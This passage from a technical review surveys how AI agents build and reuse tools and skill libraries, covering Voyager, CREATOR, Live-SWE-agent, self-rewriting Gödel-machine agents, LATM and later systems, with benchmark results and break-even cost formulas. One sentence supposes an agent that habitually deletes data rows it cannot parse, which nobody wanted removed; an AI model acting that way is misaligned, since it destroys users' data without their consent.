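| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Not reached |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Not reached |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The library can't account for most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT, because Voyager was nearly as fast without it. AutoGPT had no self-verification or curriculum and was only told to explore and collect as many items as possible. The library seems to matter more at the later levels, where there are more old skills to build on. But the evidence for that is weak, because the results for iron tools vary a lot between runs and the result for diamond tools depends on a single run.

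A second experiment better isolates the library's effect. The researchers emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. GPT-4 split each task into sub-goals, so the curriculum played no part. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so the skills were some use to a different agent.

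The researchers also removed or replaced other parts of Voyager and counted the items it found. Removing self-verification cut the count by 73%, and replacing the curriculum with a random one cut it by 93%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.

This last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the random curriculum drew from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so a beginner could be given a task that requires iron tools. The researchers also tried a curriculum written by hand, which did worse than GPT-4's, but it consisted of ten steps towards mining a diamond, and they judged it on the variety of items found. These tests are good evidence that the order of tasks matters, but they don't show that GPT-4 orders tasks better than an expert with the same goal would.

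These numbers all come from models released in early 2023. Current models write much better code, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Many later systems still follow the same cycle, though.

### What later systems changed

Voyager only adds skills. Li lists ten kinds of change that a system can make to its library, including merging, splitting, rewriting and removing skills. Almost no system makes all ten. PSN, a later system, makes six, and it can also undo a change if the agent's success on recent tasks falls too far.

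The setting has also changed, from Minecraft to websites and users' own tasks. ASI, a web-browsing agent from 2025, turns successful browsing sessions into programs and runs them before accepting them as new actions. SkillClaw revises shared skills using evidence from many users' agents. In Minecraft, an agent can practise indefinitely without doing any harm. An agent that handles someone's email or accounts can't experiment as freely, so it has to get much of its evidence from the tasks people give it.

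### What people still decide

According to Jiang and colleagues, most systems said to learn on their own still depend on a curriculum, demonstrations or a reward that people supply. People also usually provide the basic actions and set the permissions. Many companies have people write the skills too, because such skills are easier to validate and someone is accountable for them.

The hardest step to hand over is deciding where one skill ends and the next begins. Voyager mostly avoids this problem because each completed task becomes one skill. Its library therefore contains separate functions for smelting five pieces of raw iron, mining ten blocks of a certain stone and catching five fish. A human programmer would probably write one smelting function and pass it the item and the number. The researchers told GPT-4 to write generic, reusable code, but they also required every function to take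 the game character as its only input, which left no way to pass a number. Their choice of format for tasks and functions therefore partly determined the boundaries between skills.

An agent that isn't given tasks or signs of success has only a log of what it did. Suppose the Norvik log shows the agent opening a file, printing forty rows, writing a parser, comparing the count with the stated total, fixing the parser and loading the prices. From this log, the agent could write a skill for reading Norvik's lists, for reading any spreadsheet that spreads a record over several rows, or for checking an import against a stated total. The first is easiest to test, but the third would probably be useful most often.

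Jiang and colleagues call this unsupervised discovery and regard it as an open problem. They suggest adapting methods from reinforcement learning and looking for repeated action patterns or recurring sub-goals. Badhe and colleagues give more specific criteria, a lasting effect and fewer choices afterwards, but a bad habit can meet both. For example, an agent that always deletes rows it can't parse makes a lasting change and leaves itself fewer choices, and nothing in the log shows that anyone wanted those rows.

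## How does an agent build a tool in the middle of a task?

An agent that writes a tool for a single task has to notice that its present tools are clumsy, write something better, and get it working before it runs out of steps or money. It doesn't have to decide where one skill ends and the next begins. In 2023, the software around the model determined whether it needed a new tool. Agents now make that decision themselves, and some recent models write tools without any instruction to do so.

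### CREATOR: a tool for every problem

CREATOR takes every problem through the same four stages. One of the examples from Qian and colleagues is a mathematics problem with three unknowns, where the answer is the sum of the solutions:

1. **Creation.** ChatGPT writes a function that solves any system of three such equations, with comments on how to use it. The numbers in the problem play no part yet.
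2. **Decision.** In a separate call, ChatGPT reads the problem and the function, then writes code that passes in the actual numbers, adds up the results and prints the answer.
3. **Execution.** A code interpreter runs both pieces together, without the model.
4. **Rectification.** If the code crashes, ChatGPT reads the error message and rewrites the function, the call or both. If the code runs, the software accepts the printed answer.

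The first two stages separate finding a general method from getting the details right, on the idea that a model does better with one job at a time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this separation raised accuracy from 57.2% to 59.7%. The fourth stage catches only crashes, so it misses a wrong formula if the function still runs.

The table compares CREATOR with two simpler methods, using the best setting of each. TabMWP consists of word problems about tables. The Creation Challenge is a set of 2,000 questions that Qian and colleagues designed to be hard to solve with existing tools.

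| Method, all with ChatGPT | MATH | TabMWP | Creation Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 37.9% | 75.2% | 32.7% |
| A one-off program, with error correction | 53.9% | 87.3% | 62.0% |
| CREATOR | 59.7% | 94.7% | 63.8% |
| CREATOR with hints about the tool | not tested | not tested | 75.7% |

Most of CREATOR's improvement over reasoning in words comes from writing any code at all. It beat a one-off program by only 1.8 points on the Creation Challenge, the benchmark that should have favoured it most. It reached 75.7% there only when given hints about what the tool should do and its inputs and outputs. ChatGPT was apparently better at writing a tool than at working out which tool it needed. These results are dated, since the model was GPT-3.5.

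### Live-SWE-agent: a tool when the agent wants one

Live-SWE-agent, from November 2025, leaves the decision to the agent. Xia and colleagues made it by changing two pieces of text in mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is a shell. They left the loop itself alone:

1. The agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug or missing feature. Its opening instructions explain how to write a Python script and run it from the command line.
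2. At each step the model writes a short explanation and one shell command. The command can read a file, run a test, save a new script, or run a script that the agent saved earlier.
3. The harness runs the command and returns the output, followed by a reminder to look back over the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness instead sends a warning and suggests ways to view less of it, including writing a tool.
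4. The loop continues until the agent submits its fix, or until it has used 250 steps or $3.

The agent can therefore revise a tool as it learns more about the bug. But the instructions encourage it quite strongly to make tools. The reminder adds that having basic shell commands is no reason to avoid making one, and the opening text directs the agent to write at least a simple file editor. The file editor is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent can notice by itself that it needs a tool.

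### What a script adds to shell commands

Live-SWE-agent's own editor, which can replace, insert or delete text, is still useful because it prints a warning when it can't find the text to replace. An agent with only a shell often edits files with `sed`, a standard command that replaces one piece of text with another. If the old text isn't in the file, `sed` changes nothing, prints no warning and reports success, so the agent may spend several steps testing a fix it never made.

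An agent can also write a search script that skips folders that rarely matter, shows the lines around each match, and stops after 20 matches so that the results don't fill the context window. A shell command can do the same, but the agent has to get a long string of options right every time.

Some MARC library records are binary files, so printing one with an ordinary shell command produces mostly gibberish. The agent's script instead loads the file with the repository's own MARC code and prints the fields related to language, or "NOT FOUND" where there are none. The agent can then see what the code under repair extracts from each record, which is more useful for finding a bug than the raw contents.

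Nobody would have thought to supply this script in advance, because the agent first had to read the problem, find that the test cases were MARC files, and work out which fields mattered. Xia and colleagues also argue against giving an agent every conceivable tool at the start, because a long list can overwhelm or mislead it.

### Results on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass tests that it never sees. The table compares mini-SWE-agent, which has only the shell, with Live-SWE-agent, and gives the average cost per problem in brackets:

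| Model | Shell only | With self-made tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 points |

Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but all four models improved by similar amounts, so the effect is probably real. The method is also cheap. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems in four programming languages, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8%. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of hand-written code, solved 43.6% with the same model.

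Xia and colleagues also tested the two pieces of text separately, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | Problems solved | Tools per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No tool creation | 31 (62%) | 0 |
| Opening instructions only | 32 (64%) | 2.92 |
| Opening instructions and reminders | 38 (76%) | 3.28 |

The increase from 62% to 76% represents only seven more solved problems. A much better estimate of the improvement is the 4.8 points the same model gained on all 500 problems.

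In the middle row, agents without the reminders made nearly as many tools as agents with them, yet solved only one more problem than agents that made none. With the reminders, agents solved six more problems and made about a third of a tool more each. The reminders may have led to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe. But pausing regularly to take stock could help even an agent that never wrote a script, and with 50 problems, luck could account for much of the difference. Testing reminders to reflect that never mention tools would help separate these explanations.

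### Agents that rewrite themselves in advance

The inspiration for coding agents that improve their own software offline, before deployment, is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with a benchmark. One round works like this:

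1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers that have produced few new versions so far.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark problems, starting with ten. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit other code.

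Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. Part of its effort went into adding better editing tools, which Live-SWE-agent now writes in a step or two.

SICA (short for Self-Improving Coding Agent) is similar but greedier. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the best version so far always makes the next edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, object that an agent with a high score can still produce poor successors. Their system rates an agent a by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

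rating(a) = problems solved by the family / problems attempted by the family

This rating predicted the best later score in a family better than the other two systems' ratings did. When estimates based on more attempts counted for more, its correlation with that score was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for SICA's rating and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without that weighting, the gap was much smaller (0.51, 0.44 and 0.41).

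Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and Xia and colleagues later added Live-SWE-agent:

| System | Solved | Computation before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent for the three offline systems | 40.0% | None |
| SICA | 50.0% | Broke down partway |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours |
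| Live-SWE-agent | 65.0% | None |

(Xia and colleagues give 512 hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. SICA kept exceeding the model's context window after 360 of its 800 planned evaluations.)

Live-SWE-agent solved five more problems than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The offline systems used GPT-5 to edit their code and GPT-5-mini to solve the problems. Live-SWE-agent probably used GPT-5-mini too, since its 65.0% is close to the 63.0% it scored with that model on the full benchmark and well below its 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

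The difference in starting agents matters more, and most of Live-SWE-agent's lead seems to come from having a better one. With GPT-5-mini, mini-SWE-agent solves 59.8% of the full benchmark before it makes any tools. The best offline system started at 40.0% on the 60 problems and reached only 56.7%.

The two approaches score nearly the same on the full set of 500 problems. Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine a stronger starting agent and ten times as many evaluations, and its score with GPT-5-mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, 1.6 points below Live-SWE-agent. That score is inflated because the system had searched for improvements on those same 500 problems. But its score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on a related set from which Wang and colleagues had removed the overlapping problems.

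Xia and colleagues make a stronger case on cost. They put one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine at about $22,000, whereas making tools added about 12 cents per problem with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the same money would pay for tools on about 180,000 problems. Offline search has since become far cheaper. One run of the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) took 42 CPU-hours and $150, although it was on Polyglot, a set of smaller coding exercises in several languages. That $150 would pay for tools on only about 1,250 problems, which a busy company could get through fairly quickly.

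Xia and colleagues also worry that agents improved offline may work well only on the benchmark and with the model used in the search, but later evidence is more encouraging. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare several attempts before editing its code, rather than study one failure at a time. This raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same software scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers could combine the two methods, since an agent improved in this way could also write tools during a task.

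### Which models can make useful tools?

Live-SWE-agent's instructions can make a weak model perform much worse. On the 50-problem sample, GPT-5-Nano's solve rate fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the custom tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

There is better evidence that models need a minimum level of ability to benefit from building tools than that the benefit keeps growing above that level. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, and the 50-problem sample supports this. GPT-5-mini lost 2 points there, while GPT-5 gained 8 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 14. But on the full benchmark, GPT-5-mini gained 3.2 points, the same as Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four models tested on it.

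Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents simple problems to solve in deliberately awkward languages. One was Brainfuck, in which a program is a long string of symbols that move a pointer and change numbers in memory. Without being prompted to, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed.

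When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus fell from 64 problems solved out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. They then tried to teach the method to weaker models, first with written advice and then with a small library of helper code as well, drawn mostly from Opus's work. The library contained no solutions. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
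|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Advice alone had almost no effect. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use good tools but couldn't build them, and Haiku could do neither. Yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an older model than Sonnet 4.6, gained from the instructions in Live-SWE-agent, probably because a file editor is much easier to write than a Brainfuck generator. Prompting a model to make a tool helps when the model is already able to make it but hasn't thought to.

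### Do current models still gain from the prompt?

Researchers can no longer answer this question with SWE-bench Verified. When Xia and colleagues wrote their paper, Live-SWE-agent's score of 77.4% was higher than any on the benchmark's leaderboard. By April 2026 the top score was 93.9%, according to one of the benchmark's creators in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. That score leaves about 30 problems unsolved, and many of those may be faulty. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

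Small gains on the benchmark are also hard to interpret because they may not come from self-made tools. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for the benchmark, and scores rose significantly (*SWE-bench Verified*). Ordinary engineering alone could therefore produce an improvement of 3 to 5 points.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Live-SWE-agent's comparison that uses models from late 2026. The nearest evidence is from desktop tasks. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a shell and a working folder for 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long jobs in ordinary desktop applications. The agent saved at least one script or similar file in 89 of the tasks. It made 776 such files in all and ran about a quarter of them more than once. In one task, it had to find medical records among the images on a desktop,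 so it wrote a script that combined all the images into one picture and checked them together.

Lu and colleagues describe this behaviour as emergent. This behaviour and the Brainfuck generators suggest that strong models now need much less prompting to make tools than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did.

How much the tools help is less certain. With the benchmark's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27.3% of tasks at $13.9 each. With CUAWright, it fully completed 27.6% at $4.4 each, so the main benefit was a much lower cost. Its average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 62.7% to 67.9%. The older GPT-5.5 gained far more, with full completions rising from 13.9% to 25.7%. But the two harnesses differ in many ways besides tool-making. For instance, CUAWright takes a screenshot only when the agent requests one.

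Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions not to create or change files by command, and full completions fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. The instructions kept the agent from writing its own scripts, but also from editing the task's documents directly, so it had to work through menus and mouse clicks. A cleaner test would let the agent edit those documents by command and only forbid it from saving its own scripts.

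## How does a library of self-made tools grow, and when does it pay?

An agent that keeps a tool can reuse it on many tasks instead of making it again each time. But it has to find the tool whenever it needs it, and this gets harder as the library grows.

### LATM: an expensive model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, divided the work between two models. In their system, LATM, GPT-4 makes one tool for each type of problem, and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it:

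1. **Proposing.** GPT-4 reads three solved problems and writes a Python function that solves them. If the code crashes, GPT-4 reads the error message and tries again.
2. **Verification.** GPT-4 turns three more solved problems into calls to the function and checks the answers. If a check fails, it can rewrite the call but not the function.
3. **Wrapping.** GPT-4 combines the function with the working calls, which serve as examples.
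4. **Use.** GPT-3.5 reads a new problem and the wrapped tool, then writes a single call. Python computes the answer.

One type of problem gives two people's free times and asks for the earliest slot when they can meet. GPT-4's function compares each free period of one person with each free period of the other and returns the first overlap that is long enough. GPT-3.5 only has to copy the times into the right format.

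| Problem type | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with the tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4's successful attempts at making a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 3 of 5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 of 5 |
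| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% | 3 of 5 |

The last two rows exaggerate the benefit because the models without a tool had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All six types also suit a short program unusually well. But the code clearly mattered. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples of GPT-4's written reasoning instead of GPT-4's tool, its accuracy on the first two types was only 36.8% and 63.2%.

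If problems of different types arrive mixed together, a third model, the dispatcher, picks a stored tool or reports that none fits. Problems of a new type go to GPT-4 or a person until there are enough examples to make a tool. The dispatcher was right about 95% of the time, but it had at most six tools to choose from.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a task costs *b* without a tool and *a* with it, and making the tool costs *c*. Over *n* later tasks, the tool is cheaper if

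c + na < nb

Writing s = b − a for the saving per use, this becomes

n > c / s

If *s* is zero or negative, the tool never pays for itself, however often the agent uses it.

In LATM, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call. Making a tool takes at least three GPT-4 calls, or 45 units if a GPT-3.5 call costs one. Each use of the tool replaces a GPT-4 call with a GPT-3.5 call and saves 14 units, so the tool pays for itself by the fourth problem (45/14 ≈ 3.2). This estimate ignores retries and differences in the length of calls.

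Two further costs are easy to forget. Some attempts at making a tool fail, and the agent has to search its library even for tasks that no stored tool fits. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *r* the cost of a search, and *q* the share of searches that end with the agent using a tool. An average tool then pays when

n > (c / p) / (s − r / q)

The following numbers are illustrative. Making the Norvik parser takes 30,000 tokens, and each use saves 12,000.

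| Costs included | Cost per working tool | Saving per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the tool | 30,000 | 12,000 | 3 |
| Failed attempts too (60% succeed) | 50,000 | 12,000 | 5 |
| A 2,000-token search before each use | 50,000 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Searches for tasks that fit no tool (three in four) | 50,000 | 4,000 | 13 |

Failed searches do the most damage here. If only one search in six led to a use, they would cancel out the saving completely.

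The rule also leaves out accuracy. LATM's scheduling tool saves little or nothing compared with using GPT-3.5 alone, but it gives right answers where GPT-3.5 is mostly wrong. A cheap tool that sometimes loads the wrong prices could lose far more money than it saves on tokens.

### What researchers have measured

Tools make up for the work of creating them fastest when the same job recurs. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with skills that people wrote. Their system, SkillCache, records an agent using a skill once, turns the mechanical steps into programs, and leaves the steps that need judgment to the model. When the same request came again, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 81% fewer tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 used 74% fewer. The tokens saved made up for those used to write the programs after an average of 1.1 and 1.5 reuses, respectively.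 Repeating an identical request is close to the best case, but the programs also worked when the researchers made controlled changes to the requests.

Writing the programs before seeing a run worked less well. Counting the tokens spent writing them, the first use took 1.24 times as many tokens as following the skill directly. A rough calculation from Ni and colleagues' averages suggests that the programs save tokens overall after about 1.5 uses on tasks where no program visibly failed, and after more than five where one did. The programs that failed took no more tokens to write than the others, but recovering from the failures used up most of the saving.

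Skills that agents write for themselves have a worse record. In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that writing a skill and using it once took about 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as doing the task directly. On a subset of 12 tasks, reusing the skills never made up for the tokens or dollars spent writing them, and it took 9 or 14 reuses to save time.

The amount of repetition within a task probably explains part of the difference. *SkillCraft* (2026) tests agents on tasks that repeatedly need the same combinations of tool calls. Agents used each skill about two to five times within a task, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 used 62% to 79% fewer tokens. On the 49 more varied tasks in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), the median task took 9% more tokens with a skill than without one, not counting the tokens needed to write the skill. One task took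 22 times as many tokens with the skill, although its pass rate rose by 14 points.

### Test-Time Tool Evolution, step by step

In LATM, people supply solved examples of each type of problem. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, instead let a library grow while an agent works through a sequence of science problems. Their method, Test-Time Tool Evolution, can start with an empty library:

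1. **Decompose.** The model splits the problem into operations.
2. **Search.** For each operation, the software fetches the three tools with the most similar descriptions.
3. **Reuse.** If the best match reaches a threshold, the agent will use that tool, and the tool's use count rises by one.
4. **Generate.** If no match reaches the threshold, the model writes a new tool.
5. **Verify.** The software checks the syntax, runs the tool, and checks that it makes sense for the field. A tool that fails never enters the library.
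6. **Split.** The model breaks the new tool into small functions that each do one thing.
7. **Reject duplicates.** If a function's similarity to a stored one reaches a second threshold (0.8 in the experiments), the software discards it and adds one to the stored function's count. Otherwise the function enters the library with a count of one.
8. **Prune.** When the library exceeds its capacity of 500 functions, the software removes rarely used ones.
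9. **Run.** The agent runs the tools in order. If that fails, it falls back on solving the problem without them.

One problem is to calculate the molar mass of a gas (the mass of one mole) from its density, temperature and pressure. The library already had tools for converting the density and pressure and for the final multiplication, but none for calculating the volume of one mole, V = RT/P, where R is the gas constant.

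The similarity scores here are invented. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the three closest tools are one that finds a gas's pressure (0.71), a pressure converter (0.62) and a density calculator (0.55). The model writes a new function because 0.71 is below 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, the agent would have reused the first tool and got a pressure when it needed a volume. If the new function's closest match in the duplicate check scores 0.77, the function enters the library.

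At 330 kelvin and 20,000 pascals, the new function gives 137.2 litres. Multiplying by 1.23 grams per litre gives the correct answer, 169 grams. (The published trace lists 13.738 litres, which must be a slip, since it would give only 16.9 grams.)

The stated objective is to maximise

Σₜ ( 1[problem t is solved] − λ · |Lₜ| )

The first term is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, |Lₜ| is the number of tools in the library at that point, and λ is the penalty for each tool. If λ were 0.0001, a library of 500 tools would lower the score by 0.05 per problem, as much as failing one more problem in 20. Unlike the break-even rule, which counts the work of making a tool once, this objective penalizes a tool for as long as it stays in the library. It leaves out the work of making the tool, even though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing and checking tools makes the agent slower and more expensive.

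The algorithm doesn't solve this optimisation problem. It approximates a solution with its thresholds and its size limit. Growth should slow down anyway, because a fuller library is more likely to contain a match. Lu and colleagues model this as

dL/dt = g(1 − L/K) − dL

where *g* is the initial rate of new tools, *K* is the number that would cover the whole field, and *d* is the share removed at each step (the *d* in dL/dt only marks a rate of change). With two new tools per problem at first, K = 1,000 and 0.2% removed per problem, the library settles at 500 tools. The equation assumes constant pruning, though, while the algorithm prunes only when the library is over capacity.

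### Do its results hold up?

With GPT-3.5-turbo, Test-Time Tool Evolution reached an accuracy of 0.45 on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, while the next-best method, KTCE, reached 0.37. On SciEvo, Lu and colleagues' own benchmark, Test-Time Tool Evolution scored 0.62, compared with 0.56 for CheMatAgent, an agent with a fixed set of chemistry and materials tools.

They also report a reuse rate, which is the share of tools in the library *T* that the agent has used at least *k* times:

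reuse rate at k = |{t ∈ T : h(t) ≥ k}| / |T|

Here h(t) is the number of times the agent has used tool *t*.

| Uses | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo | CheMatAgent on SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 89% | 48% | 99% | 62% |
| At least 2 | 71% | 35% | 94% | 42% |
| At least 5 | 40% | 15% | 66% | 28% |
| At least 10 | 21% | 5% | 41% | 17% |

The first row includes tools that the agent used only on the problem it wrote them for, so it doesn't measure reuse in the ordinary sense. The second row includes only tools that the agent used again, so 71% is a better headline figure for SciBench than 89%.

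It is also unclear how the researchers counted uses. The algorithm gives every function a count of one when it enters the library. If the table used that count, its first row would be 100% throughout, so the table presumably uses a different count. The algorithm also wrongly credits a stored function with a use when the software rejects a duplicate of it, because the agent actually runs the tool it has just written.

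Pruning can inflate the rate as well. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tools, deletes the 500 it uses least, and uses 350 of the rest at least twice. The reuse rate at 2 is 70% for the remaining library but 35% for everything the agent made. The break-even rule should use the 35% figure, because making all 1,000 tools took work.

The SciEvo results deserve the least weight. Lu and colleagues produced SciEvo's 925 tools by running their own method on the seed questions and keeping functions that helped reach the known answers. The baseline is also inconsistent. GPT-3.5-turbo without tools scores 0.33 in the main comparison but between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on the subject, in a more detailed one, so the improvement is either 29 points or about 9. In the detailed results, GPT-4o without tools does worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo in all four subjects, which suggests a problem with the test.

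The SciBench result is better evidence that the method helped a 2023 model than that it would help a current one. A current model can easily write V = RT/P correctly, so it would probably gain less accuracy from storing the formula.

### Why search gets harder as the library grows

Suppose each irrelevant tool has a 0.1% chance of matching a task better than the right tool does. With 100 tools in the library, the right one ranks first about 91% of the time (0.999⁹⁹). With 1,000, it ranks first only 37% of the time (0.999⁹⁹⁹). Accuracy should fall more slowly in real libraries, because some requests match the right tool so clearly that no number of extra tools would change the result.

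The measured declines in search accuracy vary a lot. In *SkillGATE* (2026), similarity search became 10 points less likely to rank the right skill first when a library grew from 1,000 to 26,262 skills. A search that worked down a tree of categories lost 38 points, because one wrong turn near the top rules out the right skill. In *SkillZip* (2026), the accuracy of an existing search method, SkillDAG, fell from 72.1% to 41.8% when a library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills. Its rate of returning a skill on the right topic that did the wrong thing rose from 8.5% to 48.2%.

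Similar skills are a bigger problem than unrelated ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) proposes a formula for accuracy with a separate penalty for similarity, so even a small library can fail if its skills are too similar. Agents can easily create this problem, as Voyager did by storing a separate function for each small variation of a job.

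Skipping the search and showing the model every description doesn't solve the problem. Li cites results in which a model chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, but only 78% of the time from 128 and 64% from 256. It also costs more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, gave GPT-5.2 Codex either access to a whole library or the results of a search, and measured its average score on practical tasks:

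| Skills in library | Whole library | Similarity search | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.5 (1.85M tokens) | 21.2 (1.06M) | 32.1 (1.36M) |
| 500 | 26.0 (1.93M) | 20.7 (1.10M) | 31.4 (1.16M) |
| 1,000 | 27.4 (3.19M) | 21.5 (1.24M) | 34.4 (1.38M) |
| 2,000 | 26.7 (5.84M) | 23.8 (1.11M) | 31.3 (1.14M) |

Similarity search did badly at every size, but it didn't get worse as the library grew. It seems to do badly here mainly because it misses prerequisites. A request to analyse earthquake data resembles the description of an analysis skill, but not the description of the file converter that has to run first. Graph-of-Skills links two skills when the output of one can be the input of the other, then follows the links back from each match to its prerequisites. When Liu and colleagues let it follow links only forwards, the score on 1,000 skills fell from 34.4 to 25.3, which was worse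 than using no links (29.3).

Links between skills help only if they contain information that the descriptions lack. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) built its graph by linking skills with similar descriptions and found no benefit, because ordinary search already returned 98.6% of the linked pairs. It also cites SkillRouter, a search system tested on about 80,000 skills, whose accuracy fell by 29 to 44 points when it could search only names and descriptions instead of the full skills. That is a serious weakness for skill packages, because the agent normally sees only the name and description when it decides whether to open one.

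### SkillAny: a new search at every step

A search at the start of a task can also fail because the agent doesn't yet know what it will need. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAny*, built a web-browsing agent that searches its library again at every step, using both the user's goal and the current page:

score = α · sim(goal, skill) + (1 − α) · sim(page, skill)

With α = 0.5, a skill for filling in an address form might score 0.3 against the goal of buying a lamp and 0.9 against a checkout page, for an average of 0.6. On the shop's front page, it would score much lower. The software takes the 20 best matches and offers the agent five that differ from one another. The agent then calls one of them or takes an ordinary action, such as a click.

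The skills are short enough to use partway through a task. When a model judges a task successful, the software extracts every run of two to five steps from the record. A model picks out the runs that look reusable and turns them into code. The software then repeats the task with the new skill in place of the original steps and keeps the skill only if the task still succeeds. On average, 25.4 candidates per task yielded 4.3 skills.

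Short skills and repeated searches helped only in combination. These are GPT-4.1's success rates on shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites:

| | One search at the start | A search at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks saved as skills | 30.8% | 31.6% |
| Short runs of steps saved as skills | 27.4% | 34.6% |

The researchers found the same pattern on the two other sites they tested this way. Across all five WebArena sites, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 37.6% of tasks with SkillAny, 33.9% with the best earlier method and 28.1% without skills. The agent called a skill in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the site. Other researchers have found much less reuse in their own systems.

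Searching by the current page can also miss a skill that the agent will need later. In one task, the agent had to set the homepage address in its GitLab profile, and the library contained a skill for that. But the agent was on a page that listed projects, so the search returned skills for browsing projects. SkillAny also has no minimum score, so it offers the agent poor matches when nothing in the library fits.

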